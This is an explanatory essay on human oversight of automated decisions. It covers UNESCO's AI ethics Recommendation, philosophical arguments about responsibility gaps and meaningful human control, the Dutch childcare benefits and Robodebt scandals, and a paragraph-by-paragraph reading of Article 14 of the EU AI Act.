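GPD also saw a risk that ethical assessments might distract from assessments based purely on human rights law. This concern is reasonable because states have already accepted binding human rights obligations, while ethical principles leave them more freedom to choose. The Recommendation reduces the risk by stating that states' human rights obligations should form part of the ethical assessment.

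### Enforcement and effect

Russia proposed the words "on a voluntary basis". Several governments thought the voluntary status was obvious but agreed to include the phrase. They then used it to argue against weakening the next passage, on the role of businesses, since a voluntary text hardly needed more qualifications. Russia and Iran tried unsuccessfully to add a reference to domestic legislation to the paragraph on open data. Governments may have accepted the strong wording of paragraph 26 partly because it did not expose them to lawsuits.

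When the Recommendation was adopted, journalists asked UNESCO officials what would become of a non-binding text. According to Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021), they replied that member states realised the world "needs" the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction. This explains why governments signed but not what happens if they ignore the text. Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official in charge of the subject, placed the responsibility on governments, saying it was time for them "to reassert their role" through good regulation (AlgorithmWatch, *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, 2021).

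A voluntary text can still influence laws. GPD expected many states to look to the Recommendation for guidance because there was no global treaty on AI. AlgorithmWatch welcomed the rights the Recommendation gave people affected by AI systems and complained that the European Commission's draft AI Act, then under negotiation, lacked such language. Campaigners could therefore cite the Recommendation, which 193 states had adopted, to challenge a proposed law that offered less.

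It is much harder to establish whether anyone now receives a human decision because of paragraph 26. A country that requires one may have followed UNESCO, copied EU law or had the rule for decades. The Recommendation asks member states to monitor their own policies "credibly and transparently", with UNESCO's support, but it sets up no body to hear complaints. If a ministry let software refuse benefits with no human decision, the Recommendation would ask only that ministry's own government to report on it.

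## Why human oversight is demanded where the stakes are high

UNESCO asks for a human decision where a mistake could kill someone or do harm that is hard to undo. The EU's laws also cover decisions about jobs, credit and benefits, many of which an organisation could reverse, so irreversible harm cannot be the only reason to involve people. Supporters of human oversight give at least six reasons for it, and where people should be involved depends on the reason.

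| Reason | What it requires | Where it puts people |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Somebody who can recognise a mistake and change the result | In each decision for scattered errors; in command for errors with a common cause |
| Respect for the person judged | Somebody who listens to that person and considers their circumstances | In each decision |
| Responsibility | Somebody who understands the system, can influence it and will answer for it | Wherever the real control lies |
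| Contesting decisions | Reasons, and a reviewer with the power to change the result | In each disputed decision, afterwards |
| Caution about irreversible harm | A human decision before the harm happens | In each such decision, or in command, by keeping AI out of it |
| Public control over AI | Justification and approval before use, and the power to end it | In command |

### Errors and irreversible harm

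Error correction justifies having a handler in the benefits office only if she corrects more wrong decisions than she introduces, which experiments can measure. If the software became so accurate that no handler could improve on its decisions, this reason would favour letting it decide without review.

Caution about irreversible harm mainly affects when human review happens, because a review after an eviction comes too late. The same caution can favour letting the machine act on its own when delay would cause the harm, as in emergency braking.

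### Respect for the person judged

Suppose an applicant resigned a month before her contract ended to nurse her dying father. The system records a voluntary resignation and marks her for refusal, as the office has done with most people who resigned. The prediction may be accurate, but nobody has considered whether her reason for resigning should count.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully provide individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. A system that learns from past cases generalises by design, so more data would improve its predictions but would not provide this kind of assessment. Solove and Matsumi (2024) similarly argue that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted, and that decisions about people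 involve moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle. They add that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output.

Binns acknowledges that individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination. One handler may accept the dying father as a good reason and her colleague may not, whereas software would at least treat the two applicants alike. He also warns that using human judgment unevenly creates its own inequality. The handler who has time to read only 32 of the day's 100 files properly gives 32 people individual justice and the other 68 none, and their place in the pile may decide who gets it. His argument shows only that a person can give individual attention, since a clerk who refuses everyone who resigned is generalising just as the software does.

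Dignity is a related concern. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, said in a lecture that the individual "seems powerless in the face of machine systems", according to UKAuthority's *Judge sounds serf warning on digital public services*. If being heard matters in itself, an applicant who was not heard has a complaint even when the refusal is correct. But this is hard to turn into a rule. Huq (2020) observes in *A Right to a Human Decision* that no jurisdiction has defined precisely what such a right involves.

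Letting applicants contest a decision is less demanding for the office, because a computer could still make the decision, provided the applicant received the reasons and could take them to somebody with the power to change the result. In a later lecture, Lord Sales (2025) argued that judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, could correct individual automated decisions and also guide authorities in advance. He thought no single mechanism was sufficient, and few people who lose a modest benefit will go to court over it.

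### The responsibility gap and meaningful human control

Many people want a human to make the decision so that somebody can answer for it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, explains why learning machines make this difficult. He starts from the premise that people are responsible for an outcome only if they controlled it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the manual, which specifies what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the outcome if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.

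A machine that keeps learning after it is sold changes the rules it follows. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the people running the building gave no wrong command. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for such cases, in which nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible. He considered it unrealistic for society to close the gap by giving up these machines.

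Matthias rejects the remedy of having an expert check each result and take responsibility for it. In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist, he writes that if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. That is true of his example but not of the benefits office, which has handlers and bought the software to save their time.

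The gap is also narrower than it appears. If tests show that one in five proposed refusals is wrong and the head of the office uses the software anyway, she cannot predict which applicants will suffer, but she knows that about 20 a day will. It seems fair to hold her responsible for that. Matthias himself accepts that the lift's manufacturer might be to blame for not warning buyers about the risk.

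Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, develop this idea into a theory. They begin with autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments had called for "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on may have neither the information nor the options to affect what matters. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

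The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts on which those reasons depend. One example is software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. Benefits software makes the same kind of mistake when it treats the end of a seasonal contract as a resignation.

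The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who helps to design or use the system to understand both what it can do and that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects. The same person must understand both. If the supplier's engineers know about the fault but think the office is responsible for refusals, while the head of the office accepts responsibility but overrates the software, neither the engineers nor the head meets the condition. Adding a handler's signature would not help, because she knows less about the software than the engineers and has less power over it than her boss.

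On this account, people can control a system without approving each of its decisions, so responsibility may require human-in-command rather than human-in-the-loop oversight. But control does not guarantee decent results. An office that wants to save money by refusing people who qualify could have complete control over software that does that.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest to an automated system can protect the system's reputation by taking the blame, even if that person had little control over the outcome.

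One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps supplying cooling water. But a valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so they inferred from a misleading reading that there was too much water. Newspapers mostly blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident.

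Elish's more recent example is the Uber test car that killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. The Volvo's own automatic braking would probably have stopped the car in time, but it was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. A prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, faced a charge of negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation (Reuters, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023).

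This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a human to decide so that someone is responsible. A law that requires the benefits handler to sign each refusal puts a name on every file, but if she has under five minutes per file, the signature may mainly give the office and its supplier somebody to blame.

Defenders of oversight can reply that operators sometimes deserve part of the blame. Elish mentions concerns that the safety driver may have been looking at her phone. Elish also questions whether the driver's job was reasonable, because people are bad at taking over suddenly after watching for a long time, as Bainbridge argued in 1983.

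Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. By the time the public heard about them, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the software, and the manufacturer got the blame instead of the technicians. Elish uses the case to show that moral crumple zones are not inevitable. She is writing about public perceptions more than legal liability.

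The best reply follows from the tracing condition. If operators are blamed for what they did not control, an organisation can give them real control, with enough time, information and authority, or the law can hold responsible the people who did have control. The Platform Work Directive gives staff a little more control by protecting them from dismissal for overriding a system. But accepting this reply means accepting that a signature by itself is poor evidence of responsibility.

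### Public control over where AI is used

No handler can decide on the public's behalf whether software should judge benefit claims at all. Catelijne Muller demanded human control over that choice in 2017, and Green (2021) turns the demand into a procedure for government agencies. He thinks that policies requiring human oversight let agencies and their suppliers avoid accountability for the harm algorithms do. Under his procedure, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for a given decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. It could adopt the algorithm only after a democratic review had approved these justifications.

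Under Green's proposal, the benefits office would have to show that its handlers catch wrong refusals before it could rely on them as a safeguard. This would not prevent every bad scheme, since voters and their representatives may want harsh treatment of people on benefits. Elected governments in the Netherlands and Australia backed the policies behind two of the best-known failures of automated welfare.

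### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities pay parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and recover any excess later. In 2013 they introduced a "risk classification model" trained on past applications that officials had classified as correct or incorrect. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model gave each application points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant for manual review.

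A human was thus in the loop for exactly the people the system suspected. The civil servant could label an applicant a fraudster but was not told why the score was high. Payments stopped as soon as the model selected someone, so the review came after the harm had begun. When parents asked what was wrong with their applications or what evidence was missing, the authorities often did not answer.

A better-informed reviewer would still have had to apply harsh rules. A missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the authorities to reclaim everything a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros. If someone labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authorities assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the family lost the right to repay in instalments. The tax authorities also had to recover enough money to pay for their fraud detection, which gave them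 a reason to pursue families whether or not the accusations were right.

Some of the discrimination came directly from staff, whose judgment was supposed to protect people from crude generalisation. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

Families lost their homes, and some parents divorced. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, of whom 19,000 had received at least €30,000 in compensation. Amnesty calls the model a small part of the scandal, so the case is weak evidence about what AI does to welfare. It is still good evidence that a reviewer offers little protection if she cannot see the reasons for a score and her superiors want the money back.

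The case also only partly fits the theories. The model kept learning, as Matthias's lift does, but the people in command had chosen the rule of suspending payments before a review, and nobody needed to predict the model's behaviour to see that this would hurt innocent families.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits, matched two sets of records and did some division, so it used no AI in the usual sense. According to *Robodebt*, a page by the Australian Greens political party, the scheme replaced manual checks of people's income, and the government expected to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years.

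AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) explains that Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office supplied income figures for the whole year, so the scheme spread the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then has no work for the other 13 fortnights and correctly claims $500 in each. Her yearly income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, she appears to have been entitled to nothing, and the government demands $6,500 that she does not owe. The method works only for people with steady earnings, and The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that many students and others without standard full-time jobs do not have them.

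The pilot began in April 2015, and the scheme pursued supposed debts going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor compliant with the law on calculating income. Heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, but the government went on raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that rested even partly on averaging, but this could not undo all the harm. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that the Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

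A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the report's message as "There should have been a human in the loop", but to prevent the false debts, that person would also have needed permission to reject the averaging rule. An official who had asked the student for her payslips would have found that she owed nothing, but one who had to apply the rule would have reached the same $6,500 as the computer.

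People could contest their debts, but that did not stop the scheme either. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* notes that the letters did not explain how the debts arose, so people could hardly tell whether the debts were wrong. Some recipients appealed successfully, and a tribunal repeatedly ruled against income averaging, but each ruling corrected only one decision. The department kept using income averaging for everyone else, and nobody with command over the scheme acted on the pattern of rulings.

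The Royal Commission's recommendations mostly address these failures of command, through measures that do not require a person to approve every decision. It wanted a clear route to review, plain explanations of automated decisions, and the rules and algorithms published so that independent experts could examine them. It also asked the government to consider a body to audit automated decision-making, and recommended that officials tell senior staff about important tribunal rulings. It said frontline workers should have a say when the agency designs new programmes and a way to report problems afterwards.

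Robodebt's formula never changed and anyone could have checked it by hand, so the scheme did not create a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. Establishing who was to blame still took years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which set out its investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission, came more than a decade after the pilot began.

### When the system decides better than people

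Robodebt was worse than the manual checks it replaced, so human oversight is easy to justify in that case. It is harder to justify for a system that makes fewer mistakes than people do. Suppose that for every 100 applicants who qualify for a benefit, improved software wrongly refuses two and staff would wrongly refuse five. A law meant to protect applicants by making staff decide every claim from the beginning would then cause three more wrongful refusals for every 100 qualified applicants.

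In medicine, such a rule could lead to deaths. Matthias's cancer software was for places without an experienced pathologist, and its designers had made it very unlikely to miss a cancer. If the law required a pathologist's approval, as UNESCO's wording on diagnosis suggests it should, some patients would wait for weeks and others would get no diagnosis. The Tempe crash also suggests that relying on a human can be dangerous, since the human safety driver did not save the woman and the Volvo's automatic brakes probably would have.

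Delay matters in ordinary administration too. Lord Sales (2025) cited a British government claim that a typical application for a housing development runs to 4,000 pages and can take 18 months to approve. He thought AI, used imaginatively, could make administration more responsive to individual needs. The government's example is about helping officials, who could still make the decision. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to rewrite Article 22 goes further, since it would let companies automate more decisions.

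Defenders of human decisions can partly answer this by designing the oversight better. If the benefits office's handlers reviewed only the refusals, they might correct one of the software's two wrongful refusals, and they could not refuse anyone it had approved. Limiting review to one kind of decision is not similarly safe in cancer diagnosis, because wrongly overruling the software can lead to either a missed tumour or needless treatment.

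Another answer is that even accurate software can violate people's rights. In *Beyond “Fairness”*, Sabera argues that making the software courts use to predict reoffending fairer or more accurate would not help, because punishing people on the basis of predictions violates their right to be treated as individuals. This is persuasive for prison sentences, where someone could lose years of freedom because of what similar people did. It is much less persuasive for a biopsy, since most patients would rather have the right diagnosis than an individual but mistaken one. Benefit claims involve both kinds of question. Software may establish the date a contract ended better than a clerk, but a person has to judge whether nursing a dying father was a good reason to resign.

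Defenders of human oversight also ask how anyone knows a system is more accurate. The Dutch model learned from applications that officials had earlier classified as incorrect, so it could have matched their decisions perfectly and still repeated their mistakes. Average accuracy can also hide poor results for a particular group. NL Times (2026) reported in May that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

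The accuracy argument is therefore much stronger against requiring a person in every decision than against human command. A hospital might be right to let software clear X-rays alone. Its doctors would still have to compare the software's results with later diagnoses, because a new scanner or a different group of patients could make the software less accurate without anyone noticing.

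## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: how it was drafted and what it requires

When the EU began to turn its experts' guidelines into law, it had to choose whether high-stakes uses of AI would require a person to approve each decision or only require that a person be able to step in. The European Commission described both options in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* of February 2020. As an example of prior approval, it suggested that only a human could reject an application for social security benefits. The AI Act, adopted four years later, contains no such rule for benefits.

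### Four forms of oversight in the 2020 White Paper

The White Paper proposed six binding requirements, including human oversight, for high-risk AI only. An application would generally count as high-risk if both its sector and its use carried significant risks. A hospital's appointment system would not normally count as high-risk, even though health care is a risky sector. Recruitment software always would, because jobs matter so much to individuals.

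The Commission thought the right type and degree of oversight would vary even among high-risk systems. It listed four forms, each with an example, and said there could be others.

| Form of oversight | Example in the White Paper | In the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves the output before it takes effect | Only a human may reject an application for social security benefits | Required only for remote biometric identification |
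| The output takes effect at once, and a person can review it afterwards | An AI system rejects a credit card application, but human review must be possible | Overseers must be able to reverse an output; the applicant has no right under the Act to make them look at it |
| A person monitors the running system and can stop it | A driverless car has a stop button | Required for high-risk systems, "as appropriate and proportionate" |
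| Designers limit what the system can do | A driverless car stops when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable | Mentioned in a recital, as limits that the system itself cannot override |

None of the four forms covers the choice of whether to use a system, which the 2019 guidelines had included under human-in-command. The White Paper also proposed assigning each duty to whoever was best placed to deal with the risk. Developers would be responsible for risks from the development phase, and deployers for risks that arise in use.

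### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 text

The Commission published its draft AI Act on 21 April 2021. Article 14 already had its five paragraphs, including the references to automation bias and a stop button, but it required prior approval only for biometric identifications, not for benefit refusals or any other output. The Commission took a stricter position in a separate policy document that year, but did not make it a legal duty in the draft Act. According to *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025), the Commission wanted the final decision in law enforcement, migration and asylum always to rest with a human, a position it set out in its review of the EU's coordinated plan on AI.

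In an opinion quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Parliament warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgment and that a human in the loop cannot serve as a corrective in every case. It called for safety by design and oversight based on proper training.

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. Negotiators agreed on a compromise that December. Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July. Parliament's amendments, which the Journal printed beside the Commission's draft (European Parliament, 2024), show how far the final text moved from that draft.

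| Subject | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Adopted text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers' understanding | "Fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations | "Sufficiently understand" the relevant ones | "Properly understand" the relevant ones |
| Amount of oversight | No scale in Article 14 | Proportionate to the risks; takes account of automation and context | Commensurate with risks, autonomy and context |
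| Stopping the system | Stop button or similar procedure | Halt in a safe state, unless interference adds risk or harms performance | Halt in a safe state, with no exception |
| Biometric identification | Two people confirm it | Two competent, trained people with authority confirm it | They do so separately; exception for police, migration, border and asylum uses |
| Deployers' staff | Users follow the provider's instructions | Overseers must be competent, qualified and trained, with the necessary resources | Overseers must have competence, training, authority and support |
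| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | None | Almost all deployers in the listed sensitive areas | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain credit and insurance uses |

The change from "fully" to "properly" made the duty possible to fulfil. Nobody fully understands a large neural network, so a strict court could have found every such system unlawful under the earlier wording.

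The provision on stopping is more contentious. Switching off a system that monitors a patient's vital signs during an operation could be fatal, and the requirement that a system halt in a safe state addresses that danger. Parliament also wanted an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risk. Griesel and Matschak find it hard to understand why negotiators dropped this exception. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" may allow the same result, but a manufacturer would have to argue for it.

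The Council's influence is clearest in the exception to the two-person rule. The Czech government, which chaired the Council in late 2022, proposed exempting border control, and the final text also exempts policing, migration and asylum.

The adopted Act leaves out two provisions Parliament wanted that would have given more force to human command. The first would have barred a deployer from using a system if it could not find a detailed plan to reduce the harm to people's rights. The second would have required employers to consult workers' representatives, with a view to reaching an agreement, before using a high-risk system at work. The Act requires employers only to inform them.

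The 2026 amendments left the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

### What survives of the 2019 guidelines

The experts' guidelines appear in the Act mainly in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but impose no duties. Recital 27 of the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), restates the seven requirements of 2019 as non-binding principles, beginning with human agency and oversight. Under this principle, AI should serve people as a tool, respect their dignity and personal autonomy, and work in a way that lets people appropriately control and oversee it. The recital encourages companies and standards bodies to take the principles into account.

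The recital leaves out human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command, and Article 14 does not name them either. Griesel and Matschak still find parts of human-in-command in the Act, which requires that overseers be able to decide not to use a system in a particular situation and that deployers give them the authority they need.

Article 14 has no equivalent of the guidelines' rule that less oversight calls for more testing. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are cumulative, so a provider cannot replace oversight with more testing. Griesel and Matschak consider it unclear whether a provider that exceeds the other requirements may offer somewhat less oversight, but they see little room for this.

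Human agency has also become separate from oversight. Article 14 concerns the people who supervise a system and gives no role to the people subject to its decisions, whose interests are covered in other articles on information and explanations.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to be designed, with suitable interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider has to meet this duty before anyone uses the system. If the benefits software showed only the word "refuse", and the handler had to open another program to find the application, the supplier would have trouble arguing that she could oversee it effectively.

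Paragraph 2 says that human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. It covers risks from both the intended use and misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, a provider of software for ranking job applicants should probably expect some managers to use the scores for promotions too.

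Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures depend on the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in a button that suspends the benefits software and instruct the deployer to reassess ten refusals a day.

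Under paragraph 4, the provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers are able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations properly, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
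- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely.

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It mentions only automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, when they distrust a system that is more accurate than they are. A provider worried about Article 14 might therefore design software that encourages people to overrule it too often. The extra mistakes would harm the deployer and perhaps the people concerned. Laux and Ruschemeier read the provision as a choice to put human autonomy first, even if people sometimes err as a result.

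All five points describe abilities. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) accordingly argues that Article 14 requires a human to be able to override a system but does not require one to be present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which classifies the roles people play in running AI systems, concludes that the Act's overseer is on the loop.

The benefits office could therefore send out 100 refusals a day without anyone signing them and still argue that it follows Article 14, provided a supervisor understands the software, can reverse any refusal and can stop the system. The best counterargument is that paragraph 3 requires oversight to be commensurate with the risk. If one refusal in five is wrong and a family may lose its rent money, a regulator could insist that only a check beforehand meets that standard. The regulator would have to justify this, because Article 14 does not expressly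 require the office to check refusals before sending them. Article 22 of the GDPR separately restricts automatic refusals.

Paragraph 5 sets a special rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

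The word "separately" matters because a second check adds little if the second person defers to the first. Suppose a stadium may lawfully compare 50,000 spectators with a list of banned fans, and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in 1,000. That produces 50 false matches at each game. If a guard wrongly confirms one false match in ten, five innocent people will be turned away. A second, equally careful guard who checks independently would reduce this to one person every two games, but one who sees the first guard's verdict and simply agrees would leave it at five per game.

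The rule does not apply to police, migration, border control or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these uses, a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty or their asylum claim. The exception needs a basis in law, so a police force cannot grant it to itself, and the Act separately prohibits police decisions with adverse legal effects that rest solely on a match. People in these situations still have a weaker guarantee than people identified in other settings, such as football fans.

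### One hiring system, from supplier to rejected applicant

Suppose a small software company (the provider) sells a system that ranks job applications, and a supermarket chain (the deployer) uses it to choose whom to interview. For one round of shop jobs, 200 men and 200 women apply, and the chain has 140 interview places. The system is high-risk because recruitment is one of the areas listed in the Act, and the following duties would apply from December 2027.

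Before the sale, the company designs a screen that shows each application beside its score and the factors that most affected it. Recruiters can move an applicant up or down and can suspend the ranking. The company also specifies that the chain should have a recruiter read 40 randomly chosen applications from the bottom of the ranking in every round.

Article 13 requires the company to supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The company also includes a fairness benchmark that Laux and Ruschemeier use in a similar example. Under this benchmark, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group selected most often.

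Under Article 26, the chain must take steps to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions, and must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Before first using the system, it appoints two recruiters, has them trained and gives them written permission to depart from the ranking. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough. A chart would not show that either recruiter knows how the system works or has time to check it.

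The supermarket chain must also tell applicants that it uses the system. It does not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights under Article 27, though Parliament's version would have required it to. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Article 27 duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. A public hospital that used the same software to hire nurses would have to carry out the assessment before first use, describing its oversight measures and what it would do if the risks materialised. The benefits office would also have to assess its system.

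During the hiring round, the system proposes interviews for 80 men and 60 women, which is 40% of the men and 30% of the women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the company's benchmark.

In Laux and Ruschemeier's example, ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The recruiters have to decide what the gap between 40% and 30% means. Here, selecting one more woman would close it. With 200 of each and the same percentages, a gap this large would arise by chance in roughly one round in 25 if men and women had equal prospects, so the recruiters would have good reason to investigate. Whether the outcome is lawful depends on EU discrimination law, and the benchmark does not settle that question, since courts have relied more on context than on statistics.

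One recruiter reads the 40 low-ranked applications and finds several strong candidates who had spent two years caring for children. The system marks down any long break in employment. She can invite those candidates, but others like them remain among the 220 low-ranked applications that nobody has opened. At five minutes each, one person could read all 260 applications that the system did not select in less than three working days. Article 14 does not require anyone to read them all, though Article 22 of the GDPR may prevent the chain from rejecting people automatically.

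The people in the chain also have to consider the system as a whole. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) lists monitoring the system among the deployer's duties, along with informing those concerned and suspending use if a risk appears. A recruiter who corrects a few rankings each round without reporting the fault would help those candidates but leave the fault in place for every other employer that bought the software.

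If the chain rejects a woman the system ranked 310th, she can ask it for an explanation under Article 86. The right covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk system in any of the listed areas except critical infrastructure. The decision must significantly affect her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The chain must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and it cannot refuse just because a recruiter made the final choice. If she learns that her two years at home counted against her, she has useful evidence for a discrimination claim. But Article 86 does not entitle her to have anyone reconsider her application.

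Article 99 allows fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. If the chain has a turnover of two billion euros, it risks a fine of up to 60 million for breaching Article 26. The software company, with a turnover of five million, risks at most 150,000 for a design that breaches Article 14, although its fault affects every customer. These limits do not cover breaches of Article 27 or Article 86, so penalties for a missing assessment or explanation depend on national rules. Each member state also decides how far it will fine public bodies, so the benefits office might pay nothing.

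### Legal criticisms and replies

The Act does not define "effective" oversight. Griesel and Matschak point out that it does not specify how many qualified staff a deployer needs, how often they must check, or whether an outside firm may do the work. They doubt that such flexibility suits high-risk uses. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) offers a more precise test, under which overseers need enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Articles 14 and 26 largely cover power and information. A law can do less about intentions, which automation bias may undermine.

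Article 14 has to cover insulin pumps as well as recruitment software, and a fixed number of checks would be wrong for at least one of them. Technical standards can add detail for particular uses. These are fair reasons not to set staffing levels in the article, but they do not explain why the Act never expressly requires a deployer to measure whether its overseers catch errors.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 demands effective oversight, a provider that displays a warning about automation bias must also assess whether the warning works. If courts accept this argument, the article will be considerably stricter than it looks.

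Proving a breach would still be difficult. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision seldom shows that automation bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts, who could look for signs of inattention in the timing of overseers' decisions. In the benefits office, a record of 100 confirmed refusals in 20 minutes would be convincing. Records are less helpful in hiring, because people may disagree about whether the original ranking was unfair.

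Another objection concerns how duties are divided between providers and deployers. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling human overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but many of the bias's causes, including workload, training and the working environment, are under the deployer's control. A provider cannot, for example, stop a benefits office from giving one handler 100 files a day. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that the Act is more prescriptive for providers, and that the deployer's only explicit oversight obligation is to use competent people with the necessary training and authority.

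Laux and Ruschemeier suggest reading Articles 14 and 26 together, so that the "competence, training" and "support" in Article 26 include measures against automation bias. Providers could also address the problem in their instructions, which deployers have to follow. If the benefits software came with a limit of 32 files per handler per day, the office would find it hard to justify 100. However, Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when implementing the provider's measures (activeMind.legal, *Article 26*). A supplier that sets such a limit may also lose the contract to a competitor that does not.

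Even a well-staffed deployer may not know which training works. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research centre, says in Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that judges have plenty of legal training but there is little research on how to help them judge AI advice better. He also complains that too many people see oversight as a "panacea".

Article 14 gives people harmed by an AI system no claim of their own, which for them is its most serious gap. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation and complain to the market surveillance authority, but cannot demand that a human reconsider the application. This follows from the Act's origins in product safety law, which mainly regulates what companies may sell.

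The usual reply is that other laws provide the missing rights. Discrimination law may give her compensation, and Article 22 of the GDPR may entitle her to human intervention. Laux and Ruschemeier add that a company can comply with Articles 14 and 26 and still make a solely automated decision under the GDPR, so having trained overseers is no defence against a claim under Article 22. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* argues that well-run oversight under Article 14 may protect people better than a reviewer who approves everything. That is plausible for a fault that affects many applicants, such as the penalty for career breaks, but not for a single misread application.

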